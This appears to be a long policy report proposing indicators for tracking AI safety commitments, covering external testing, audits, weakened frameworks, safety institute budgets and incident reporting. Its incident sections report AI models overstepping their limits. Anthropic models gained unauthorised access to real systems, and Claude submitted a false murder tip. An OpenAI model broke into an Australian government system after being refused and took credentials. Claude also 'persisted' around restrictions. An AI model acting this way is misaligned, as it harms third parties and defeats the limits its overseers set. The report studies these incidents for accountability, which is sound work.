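That result depends on what counts as a tie. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, and some decline. It also gives them free use of its models for testing, which a very strict scorer might call a payment. An Illinois law on frontier AI, SB 315, sets a looser standard of independence for auditors. The company may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result and neither side has a financial interest in the other. Under that rule Google DeepMind would probably pass as well. The strict version is better for a headline figure because outsiders can apply it without reading contracts. But it makes the indicator depend on a few government institutes, and if their budgets shrink, the score will fall through no fault of the companies.

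A pass also doesn't show how good the test was. The longest continuous access that OpenAI or Google DeepMind reported giving any tester was between two and three weeks. OpenAI must approve pre-release results before testers publish them, and it has the final say on what appears in the system card. In the study of frameworks, all twelve companies scored 0% on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. A second yes/no question, on whether the tester could publish without the company's consent, would identify such publishing restrictions.

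Finally, companies decide which releases are "major", so a tracker should set its own rule, such as counting every model that becomes the company's most capable one on general sale.

### Audits of adherence

An adherence audit checks whether a company did what it committed to in its framework, which is different from testing a model. Accenture's work inside Anthropic, for example, would count as one only if Accenture also published a judgement on whether Anthropic had followed its own policy.

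Companies in other risky industries usually have an internal audit function too, staff who check the rest of the company and report separately from the people they check. In the study, seven of the twelve AI companies scored 0% on internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. (One passage puts the number at nine, but the paper names only these seven and scores the other five above zero.) Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for stating that its framework falls under the company's independent internal audit.

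Some companies promise external checks, but probably none has published a summary of a completed audit of its adherence to its commitments. G42 committed to yearly external audits of compliance. Anthropic committed to a third-party review about once a year, covering whether it followed its main procedures but not whether the results were safe. OpenAI promises outside audits of its security controls only. The Future of Life Institute found no audit function in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It also found no sign in the model documentation of any of the nine companies it assessed that outsiders had reviewed the company's own safety evaluations.

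Anthropic's review of its own compliance shows what a real audit might find. In October 2024 the company reported that it had fallen short of its policy in several ways during the first year. It had finished one round of evaluations three days past the three-month limit, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged the effect on safety minimal. It also extended the limit to six months so that teams would not rush. A tracker should record the company's openness about these lapses and its relaxed limit under separate indicators.

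This indicator should have a much better source from 2028, when the Illinois law will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year and to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

A company can easily comply with a vague safety framework. If the framework says only "we may consider pausing," an auditor will find full compliance whatever the company does. A clean audit therefore means little unless the company also does well on measurable thresholds.

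### Testing before internal use

A company's staff often use a model for weeks or months before the public can. During that time, the model may write the company's code and work with its most sensitive systems. One risk is that a model with that access sabotages the training of its successors. Tests that finish just before public release come too late to guard against this.

Of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, only OpenAI disclosed when outside testing took place relative to internal use. Outside testers finished testing GPT-5.5 only after a period of broad use inside the company, though OpenAI's own staff may have tested the model earlier. The other eight companies disclosed no comparable information, so nobody outside can calculate this share for any company.

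Outsiders can't calculate the share of a company's models that were tested for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use, because they don't know how many models the company uses internally. A tracker could count only the models that were later released, but that would leave out the ones outsiders never get to examine. A better first indicator, which the public can check, is whether the company published the dates when it began wide internal use of a model and when it finished testing that model for dangerous capabilities. No company clearly does this at present. California's SB 53 may help, since it requires large developers to describe how they review their risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company.

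### Weakened commitments and the pledge to pause

The best-known change concerns Anthropic's promise to pause training. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The second version kept the promise but added in a footnote that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. An edit in April added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

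Anthropic gave several reasons: its capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, governments had moved slowly, and one company might not be able to achieve the safeguards planned for the most capable models alone. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, adds two more from Anthropic's case. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, less careful developers would set the pace. And a rule with severe consequences for crossing a threshold gave the company a motive not to admit to crossing one.

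Critics object that Anthropic had let people believe its policy was firmer. One, replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did, and called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reported that many outsiders regard the change as a broken commitment, and that some now put no weight on any laboratory's safety promises. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people should judge each change on its merits, because a strong presumption against changing anything makes companies afraid to admit mistakes.

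Williams and Freund take a position between the two. They think that Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause and that an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep, but also that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. That seems right. The indicator only has to record that Anthropic withdrew a commitment and published its reasons, whether or not the change was wise.

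A useful definition of notice would require companies to publish a new version some weeks before it takes effect. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so nobody outside the company could object beforehand. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its recent versions but lists none for 3.0, which changed the most.

A scorer should count each changed commitment, not each revision of a policy. In version 3.0, Anthropic also moved protection of its model weights against state-backed theft from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It stopped promising a written safety case for models able to do an entry-level researcher's job. It also removed radiological and nuclear risks, for which Williams and Freund found no explanation. That makes at least four weakened commitments, at least one of them unexplained, in a revision that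 was otherwise unusually well explained. The revision also added regular public risk reports and a list of dated safety goals. A tracker should therefore record strengthened commitments in a separate column, because counting only the weakened ones would mislead readers.

Other companies have explained less. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind weakened its framework in five ways between versions 2.0 and 3.0, without clear justification. For example, a threshold that had mentioned doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress now refers to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and an unnamed "appropriate governance function" replaced three named review councils. The new version also lets Google DeepMind justify a release on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond what competitors have already created. The February 2025 text had already warned that Google's adoption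 of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, reasoning that some safeguards do little good unless everyone uses them.

xAI's draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them, and the final framework in August left them out. xAI also changed "would" to "may" throughout. It could answer that a draft isn't a commitment, but METR had listed that draft among the published frameworks. If a draft counts towards keeping the Seoul promise, removing its thresholds should count as a withdrawal.

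Reviewers for the AI Safety Index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided their pledges to pause. In December 2025, METR had listed all four among nine companies with conditions for halting a release. The findings differ partly because Anthropic rewrote its pledge two months after METR's review. The rest of the difference is probably because METR recorded whether a company had such conditions, while the reviewers assessed whether the conditions would actually make a company stop.

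This indicator perversely favors companies that promise less. Mistral gets a perfect score because it has published no framework and so has nothing to withdraw, while Anthropic has had the most to take back because it promised the most. Dividing by the number of commitments in the earlier version helps a little, but the figure should always appear beside the measurable-framework result. The EU's code should make the counting easier because signatories must attach a changelog to every update, saying what changed and why.

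### Why a published framework may not bind

A company's framework may promise stronger safeguards for models above a threshold. If a new model does well on tests of biological-weapons knowledge, the company first has to decide whether the model has crossed that threshold. If the threshold is "meaningful" help to a novice, the company's own staff decide what counts as meaningful, and a product launch depends on their decision.

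If a company decides that a model has crossed a risk threshold, it must choose safeguards, but its framework often doesn't specify which ones. Google DeepMind describes measures it "may include", and Meta's 2025 framework promised protection against theft only as far as was "commercially practicable". OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. It must acknowledge this publicly, keep the overall risk from rising and stay more protective than the other developer, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions. When several companies have such clauses, each can use another's lower standard to justify lowering its own.

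Executives usually decide whether to proceed. OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, although a board committee may reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide, and they need the board's approval only when a comparison with competitors plays a major part. xAI does not say who decides. Even if every step favours stopping, a company can amend its framework at any time.

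Outside enforcement is only beginning. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but according to Stelling and colleagues it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to commit to less, because a company can be fined for skipping a model if its framework says it "will" test every model, but not if it says it "may".

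## Indicators for governments

California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the threat has little effect unless someone in the state government checks compliance. A tracker therefore needs indicators for governments too. The table defines four, each with a figure for one country.

| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments in use | Commitments with a rule or body in force and a dated record that someone used it in the past 12 months | All AI commitments the country has signed that require it to act | Official gazettes, regulators' decisions and annual reports |
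| Testing body | Conditions the country's testing body meets: legal power to obtain a frontier model, enough technical staff, enough budget | 3 | Statutes, budget documents, staff figures |
| Developers examined | Frontier developers that a public body examined in the past 12 months, by testing a model or checking a safety framework | All frontier developers with headquarters in the country | The body's reports, system cards |
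| Government's own AI | Systems that a public register lists, with a way to challenge their decisions | All AI systems that public bodies use in decisions about people | Registers, checks by the national audit office |

The Paris Call's promise of safe channels for whistleblowers is an example of how to score "commitments in use". A country has a rule in force once a law protects AI company staff who report dangers and names an office to receive the reports. It has evidence of use once that office publishes a record of the reports it handled. If the office exists but has published nothing, the scorer should write "in force, no evidence of use" instead of "no", because the country has done part of what it promised.

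The denominator leaves out sentences that require nothing of the signatory, which removes almost all of the New Delhi declaration. A country that has signed only that text scores 0 out of 0. The scorer should report this as "no commitments", since leaving the country out would hide that it has made none.

### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The closest existing measure is the Global Index on Responsible AI, compiled by the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank. The second edition came out in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. It covers 135 countries and uses evidence from 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025, before the New Delhi declaration.

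According to the publisher's announcement, carried by Zawya, the index covers five dimensions: trust and safety, labour and skills, inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, and the use of AI to deliver public services. The severe risks that dominated the Bletchley and Seoul texts are only a small part of its scope.

Each indicator in the index covers one topic, such as children's rights or AI literacy. For every country, the researchers record whether the government has a framework on the topic, which may be a law, a strategy or a set of guidelines. They separately record whether there is evidence that the government has implemented it.

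LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024) describes how the index's first edition turned such records into scores. The edition covered 19 topics and used three kinds of evidence, called pillars: government frameworks, government actions, and the work of non-state actors such as universities. The researchers then adjusted the results with coefficients from World Bank and Freedom House data on matters such as the rule of law, corruption and freedom of expression.

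Georgia's result in the first edition shows the arithmetic. IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia’s Results* gives the country 28.30 for frameworks, 7.93 for government actions and 16.69 for non-state actors. Its overall score was 17.83, which put it 60th of 138 countries. Weights of 40%, 40% and 20% reproduce that total:

0.4 × 28.30 + 0.4 × 7.93 + 0.2 × 16.69 = 17.83

If those are the weights, a fifth of the score came from people outside the government. That is reasonable in an assessment of a whole country, but a tracker of government promises should use only the two government pillars. For Georgia, the most useful result is the gap between 28.30 and 7.93, which shows that the government had written much more than it had done.

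The coefficients are one way to make scores comparable between legal systems, but they give two countries with identical AI laws different scores if one has weaker courts. A country's score can also rise when its corruption rating improves, even if its AI policy has not changed. The adjustment is an informed guess about how well a government enforces its laws in general, but a tracker needs evidence about the AI law itself.

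In the second edition, the average score was about 35 out of 100. Countries in the Global North averaged 55 and those in the Global South 27. The researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases where a framework was active, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South. For example, 55 countries had a framework on children's rights, and 27 of them showed evidence of implementation.

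The 55% figure is probably the best available baseline for "commitments in use", but it covers frameworks that governments have written for themselves. Some commitments may have produced no framework at all, so the share of commitments in use is probably lower. On the other hand, researchers miss implementation that governments have not documented publicly, and they would miss more if they looked only at countries with frameworks. On AI literacy, 71 countries had a framework but 106 showed some activity, so at least 35 were acting without one.

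Growth figures from the index also need careful interpretation. The average number of topics that Global South countries cover in their frameworks rose by 88% between editions, from 2.5 to 4.7, while the Global North average rose by 35%, from 8.2 to 11.1. Despite the South's faster percentage growth, the gap between the two widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4. In addition, 78% of the framework cases in the South are non-binding, compared with 42% in the North.

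### Why laws are easy to count and enforcement is not

A law is a public, dated document, so scorers can check from abroad in an afternoon whether it exists, and two scorers will nearly always agree.

Enforcement requires a regulator to hire staff, learn of a possible breach, investigate, reach a decision and make the company comply, and most of this happens in private. A case may end at any stage without a public trace, for instance when a company fixes the problem after a phone call from the regulator. That may be the best outcome for the public, but someone scoring governments from public records cannot count it.

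Even published fines are hard to interpret. Suppose that one country's regulator fined ten AI companies last year and another's fined none. The companies in the second country may have followed the rules, or the regulator may not have investigated any of them. Telling which is true would require knowing how many breaches occurred, which nobody knows.

Inspections are a better indicator because the regulator decides how many to carry out. A regulator that inspected 40 companies and found two breaches has shown that it enforces the law, whether or not it fined anyone. For example, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) points out that the US government crashes cars into walls, analyses the results and shares them with the public. Outsiders can therefore see what it tested without waiting for a court case.

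New laws need the same "not yet due" entry as the White House accord's deadlines. Illinois will not require audits of frontier developers until 2028. If a scorer recorded "no evidence of use" in 2027, Illinois would look worse than a state that had passed no law and so had no entry.

Counting laws also gives governments the wrong incentive, because a strategy costs little to publish and raises the score at once, while an inspectorate costs money every year. Of 215 recent AI frameworks in the Global Index, 164 are non-binding. The index did not cause this, but a tracker that gave the same credit to a strategy and a staffed regulator would encourage more non-binding frameworks.

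### How the G7 Research Group scores compliance

The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars, students and professionals based at the University of Toronto, has published yearly reports since 1996 on how well G7 members keep their summit promises. Its volunteer analysts select about 20 commitments from each summit, search public sources for relevant actions taken over a year, and score every member on each commitment. A score of +1 means full compliance, 0 means partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 means failure to comply or action against the commitment.

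At the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, the leaders promised to steer AI so that it makes working life more inclusive and gives people equal opportunities there. That text has no quantity, and its only deadline is the one the analysts supply, the next summit. Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*, turned it into a test by defining its words one by one and then sorting government actions into strong and weak ones. Funding a retraining programme or leading a summit on AI and work is strong, and attending a meeting or voicing support is weak. The scores follow from the count:

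- +1 for at least four strong actions
- 0 for one to three strong actions, or at least four weak ones
- −1 for no strong actions and fewer than four weak ones, for action against the commitment, or for promoting AI at work without doing anything for inclusion

The table gives the results. It also includes two AI commitments from the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, which the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) scored on the same scale.

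| Member | Inclusive AI at work (2024) | AI adoption by small firms (2025) | AI for energy systems (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| France | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Germany | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Italy | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Japan | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| United States | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| European Union | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Average | +0.88 (94%) | +0.75 (88%) | +0.75 (88%) |

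France's score of 0 for 2024 is doubtful. The analyst credited it with only a few strong actions and noted that it had not allocated significant money or reformed its laws, although the written guidelines require neither. The entry lists a training module on AI for finance ministry staff, €400,000 for an AI workshop in Toulon that would create about 30 jobs, the Paris AI summit and its events on the future of work, and a partnership between a national research institute and a university. A reader who applied the guidelines literally could count those as four strong actions and give France +1.

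Germany got +1 partly on evidence that applies equally to France. Different analysts wrote the two countries' entries, and only the German one mentions that the EU's AI Act came into force, though the Act binds both countries. EU governments had approved the Act before the Apulia summit, so it can't be a result of the promise made there. A tracker that used this method would need one person to compare all the countries on each commitment and a baseline of what each government was already doing.

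The group's percentages are easy to misread as the share of commitments that members kept. The group converts its scale so that −1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%. Average compliance for the 20 Kananaskis commitments was +0.61, or 80%. Of the 160 scores behind that average, 106 are +1, 45 are 0 and nine are −1, so members fully complied in only 66% of cases.

The scoring also covers few AI commitments. Scott's *G7 France* counts 33 technology commitments in 2024, over 85% of them on AI, and a record 70 in 2025, just over 67% of them on AI. Of these roughly 28 and 47 AI commitments, the group scored one from 2024 and two from 2025. None of the three is about the safety of AI models. The two from 2025 concern getting more people to use AI, so a government could score +1 on both while doing nothing about AI's risks.

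The method is still worth copying for vague promises. It produces a written test for each commitment and a dated, sourced list of actions for each country. Outsiders need these records to dispute the French score. The group also invites corrections and will recalculate a score if it receives new evidence. The main change for an AI safety tracker would be to score every safety commitment instead of a sample.

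### What UNESCO's readiness assessment is for

The Readiness Assessment Methodology of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, assesses how ready countries are to apply its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, rather than scoring their compliance. UNESCO's member states unanimously adopted the Recommendation in November 2021 and then asked for help in assessing their readiness. According to UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology*, its staff developed the tool with guidance from a group of experts. They broke down the areas listed in the Recommendation into more concrete indicators covering law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. The assessment examines whether existing laws and policies are adequate and whether public servants have the necessary technical skills, according to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than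 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*.

Governments take part in their own assessments under UNESCO's AI readiness methodology, which about 50 countries are now using. Chile was the first country to finish, in under a year. Indice Latam reports that a Chilean consulting firm did the work under contract to UNESCO and in direct collaboration with a ministry. India's assessment took eighteen months and drew on consultations with more than 600 people and organisations, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*.

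Working with the government gives assessors access to officials and documents that outsiders would not see. It could also lead them to soften their criticism, but the published reports do identify gaps. OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) notes that Cambodia had no finalised national AI strategy and some fragmentation among its institutions. India's report calls for stronger legal frameworks and better coordination between national and regional authorities.

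The assessment describes conditions in a country at one moment. It does not measure whether the country has kept its promises, such as those in the Bletchley and Seoul texts. It is also not meant to rank countries, and it differs from formal peer review, in which other governments examine the record. Some of what it reports has little to do with safety, such as India's 16% share of global AI talent and its 86,000 AI patents since 2010. It does not establish whether anyone in the country can test a frontier model.

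A tracker can use the reports as a baseline. Cambodia's, for instance, gives a dated starting point for checking any later claim that the country has built an institution. Counting a finished assessment as a commitment in use would be a mistake, because a government can complete one and act on none of its findings.

### Budgets of the safety institutes

The "testing body" indicator requires evidence of power, staff and money, and money is the easiest to find. The most public information is available on the British and American institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation inside the science ministry that tests leading models before their release. The American body began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and recently changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and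 Standards for Super Intelligence.

| | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About £66 million | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan |
| Staff | More than three times the US number | – |
| Legal power to regulate developers | No | No |
| Publishes assessments of models | Yes | Stopped in June 2026 |
| Money proposed or announced | An additional £120 million | $27 million requested for fiscal 2027 |

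Estimates of the gap between the American and British budgets differ depending on whether they count a loan as US funding. ABC News puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the UK almost six times the US funding. Mint's *AI oversight* reports a British budget of £66 million, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. That is between eight and nine times the $10 million that Congress appropriated, and just under six times the $15 million total that includes a year's share of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. A tracker should use the appropriation, because the loan will run out. Congress has given the center the same $10 million for three years in a row, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

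The comparison changes far more if the scorer divides spending by the government's total budget. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to spend the same share of its budget as the UK. Budget share is useful for showing priorities, but it is a poor guide to capacity because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. The cash amount is therefore the better measure for this indicator.

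Judging whether a budget is adequate is harder than comparing two budgets. IFP estimated that the US center would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of the tasks assigned to it by the administration's AI plan, and $84 million for a full version. By these estimates, the UK institute has enough money and the US center falls short even of the minimum. However, IFP checked its estimates against staffing at peer institutions, including the UK institute, so the UK result is not very surprising. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind a bill that would give the center $20 million a year, told a House hearing that it would eventually need closer to $100 million.

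Announced funding is a poor measure of yearly spending. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the UK institute an additional £120 million but gives no period. The money would nearly triple the institute's annual budget if spent in one year, but increase it by less than half if spread over four. The same announcement includes a new AI biosecurity lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Counting such credits as part of a testing body's budget would raise the government's score because of contributions from the companies it is supposed to test.

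Neither institute has regulatory powers, whatever its budget, so both depend on developers' cooperation. The UK scores 2 out of 3 on the three-part test if IFP's full budget is the standard and the UK institute's staff is large enough. The US probably scores 0. The European Commission is more likely to pass the part on legal power because the AI Act gives it powers over general-purpose models.

A government can have power over models without giving that power to its technical experts. In 2026 the US administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models and delayed an OpenAI release, and Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in both decisions. The center has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but no one in the federal government is legally required to listen to it. A tracker should therefore record whether a government's AI body can obtain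 a model and whether anyone must act on its findings.

The center may be becoming less independent. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could soften the center's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money. Both could happen, in which case the indicator's score would rise even though the tests had become less valuable.

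### Developers examined in the past year

An institute may have money and staff and still examine few companies, so a tracker should also count the companies it examines. For the US, the denominator might be the five American companies in the AI Safety Index: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. Of their flagship models in spring 2026, only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came with a disclosure that the US institute, CAISI, had tested it, which gives 1 out of 5. Transformer reports that CAISI also seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the administration took it offline. Counting press reports as evidence would raise the figure to 2 out of 5.

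The true figure could be higher. CAISI had testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, but in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the web page describing them without explanation. An agreement doesn't show that a test took place, so none of these companies should count until someone publishes a result. The center stopped publishing its assessments in June, so the American score may fall next year even if the center's staff examine more models. The tracker should show "not disclosed" separately from "not examined".

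The UK scores 0 out of 1 under the table's definition, which assigns developers to countries by headquarters, even though it examines American companies more visibly than the American government does. The British institute found several vulnerabilities in recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, but this work does not count toward the UK's score because neither company has its headquarters there. Google DeepMind is the main frontier developer that does, and its disclosed testers for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not include a government institute.

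It is better to keep defining a country's developers by headquarters, since the home government has the most leverage over a company, and to add a second column for foreign developers examined. This gives the UK credit for its work and still shows that no government institute is known to have tested the London company's flagship model. Counting every developer that sells in a country would also credit the UK, but it would put nearly every frontier company in nearly every country's denominator, and a small country would score zero for not repeating tests that the UK had already done.

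### The government's own use of AI

Governments also use AI in welfare, policing, migration and health care, where a wrong decision can cost someone an income or a home. They disclose little about this use. In the second Global Index, 58% of countries had some framework on transparency in AI, but only 18%, or about 24 countries, required disclosure of the government's own AI systems, the weakest result of any indicator. The index also found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 of the 135 countries.

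The 18% figure is the share of countries that have a rule, not the share of AI systems the public can look up. A government without a complete list of its systems cannot calculate the second share, but its national audit office can estimate it from a sample. Suppose auditors draw 50 AI systems from procurement records and find that 20 are on the public register and that 12 of those entries explain how to challenge a decision. The score is 12 out of 50, or 24%. Dividing by the 20 registered systems would give 60% and reward the government for leaving the other 30 off the register.

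A system should pass the redress indicator only if the people it affects learn that AI played a part in the decision and a named official can change the outcome. A contact address alone is not enough. The public body should also report how many people challenged decisions and how many succeeded. These figures are useful to reviewers but make poor targets, because a high success rate may come from a bad system or from a good appeals office.

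This indicator is most likely to miss systems that are exempt from the register. A government can leave out its police and intelligence services for reasons of secrecy and still score well on the remaining systems. Some secrecy is legitimate, but surveillance is one of the misuses that the Global Index's publisher singles out. The tracker should therefore list the exempt agencies next to the score, and the audit office should include their systems in its sample even if it can publish only the totals.

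## Counting incidents and timing reports

Most of the indicators described so far show only whether a rule or body exists, or whether anyone uses it. A government can list all its AI systems on a public register, for example, while some of them continue to harm people. The closest thing to an outcome indicator is the number of serious incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused significant harm. This indicator is imperfect because the disasters that worried governments at Bletchley and Seoul are too rare to count, so a tracker has to count smaller events and assume that they are informative about larger ones.

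### Why the raw count misleads

The number of incidents per year would be the simplest indicator, but it rises when companies look harder for incidents or people use AI more, as well as when safety gets worse.

Anthropic's searches show the first effect. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 records and found three incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that a much larger search found four. The same models appear in both accounts, so the four probably include the original three. A company that did not search would have reported no incidents and looked safer.

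Dividing incidents by the number of records searched does not solve the problem. Three incidents in 141,000 records is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, but Anthropic's models did not become that much safer between the two searches. The second search presumably included a lot of routine activity in which nothing could go wrong.

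Wider use can raise the number of incidents even when the rate per task falls. Suppose people give an AI system one million tasks in the first year, with 10 incidents, and three million in the second, with 15. The count rises by half, while the rate falls from 10 incidents per million tasks to 5. The rate is the better measure of safety, but calculating it would require companies to publish how many tasks their systems carry out.

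A scorer must also decide what counts as one incident. When OpenAI's models searched for Australian statistics in June 2026, their activity involved the websites of four public bodies. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI said a model had gained non-public access at one of them, Services Australia. At another, the downloaded material appears to have been public. Depending on the rule, this could count as anything from one to four incidents. The best rule is probably to count one incident for each organisation whose systems a model entered or altered without permission.

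### Three indicators that depend less on the total

A tracker should publish the count, but its KPIs should measure what companies do once an incident has happened.

| Indicator | Calculation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Median reporting delay | Days from the company's discovery of a serious incident to its first notice to the authority or the people affected, as a median for the year | Statements by companies and authorities |
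| Reported on time | Incidents reported within the legal deadline, divided by all incidents that the law required the company to report | Authorities' records |
| Published remedy | Incidents for which the company has published a specific change that it has already made, divided by all its known serious incidents from at least six months ago | Company reports |

"Discovery" should mean the first day on which anyone at the company had good reason to suspect the incident. If it meant the day the company finished its investigation, the recorded delay would leave out the time spent investigating, however long that took.

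The six months in the last indicator are the tracker's own choice. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a final report is due within 60 days of an incident being "resolved". An incident counts as resolved once the company adopts corrective measures, so the 60 days never start if it adopts none.

### Two delays from 2026

On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description in the area. The site's filter marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude had instructions not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything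 destructive, but that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

The Australian case was more serious. OpenAI had asked an internal model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. After the Medicare statistics portal refused some of its requests, the model gained access to the underlying system, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records.

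The Philadelphia dates below come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) and the Australian ones from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026).

| | Philadelphia | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 18 July | 18 June |
| Company discovered it | 28 September | 11 August |
| Company told the public body | 7 October | 10 September |
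| Days to discover | 72 | 54 |
| Reporting delay in days | 9 | 30 |
| Total days | 81 | 84 |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's total times to detect and report the incident differed by only three days, though published accounts suggest a gap of about a month. Philadelphia's police complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" by Anthropic, while the Associated Press, in Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), wrote that OpenAI had waited nearly three months. Anthropic took longer to detect the incident, but OpenAI took more than three times as long to report it than Anthropic did.

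In both cases, most of the time passed before the company knew of the incident, so a tracker should publish the days to discovery next to the reporting delay. Otherwise a company that barely monitors its models could appear to report promptly. Anthropic's July disclosure is a third example. By Anthropic's account, the earliest incident dated from April and the company began its review on 23 July, at least 84 days later. OpenAI found the Australian breach because it had started re-examining old activity after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

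ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the 30 days it took to "validating and investigating the facts". Companies need some time to avoid raising false alarms, but a first notice can be incomplete, as EU law explicitly allows. When a model has entered a system, the owner also needs to know quickly so it can change its passwords, and in this case the model had retrieved credentials.

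The Australian notice also went to the wrong place. OpenAI emailed a public mailbox that officials checked once a day and that tended to receive hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Services Australia alerted the national cyber security authorities five days later. The indicator should count only the 30 days until the email arrived, because the government was responsible for the other five. A tracker can record those five days as an indicator of the government's own performance.

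Six days after that email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which covered the Australian breach. According to Tom's Hardware, cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", so the published reports came from faster tracks. A count of that week's published reports would therefore have missed the incident that harmed an outsider.

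Both companies published information about remedies. Anthropic told the police that it had ended the automated test and added a validation step for future ones, and Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the company was also changing its training. The first two changes count as a yes. OpenAI's promise to help Australia develop ways of handling such incidents would not count, although its statement also covered changes it had already made. A yes does not mean that the remedy works. Anthropic said that most of the behaviour it had found was "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. A rule against submitting forms would prevent another false tip but would not fix this persistence, so reviewers should check whether similar incidents recur.

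### Legal definitions and deadlines

The EU has two sets of rules, one for frontier models and one for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or border control. California and New York regulate only frontier developers.

| | EU, frontier models | EU, high-risk systems | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
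| If death or serious injury is imminent | No separate deadline | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| The clock starts when the company | Becomes aware of its model's involvement | Becomes aware of the incident | Discovers the incident | Determines, or has facts for a reasonable belief, that it happened |
| Takes effect | August 2025 | December 2027 in practice | Already in force | 1 January 2027 |

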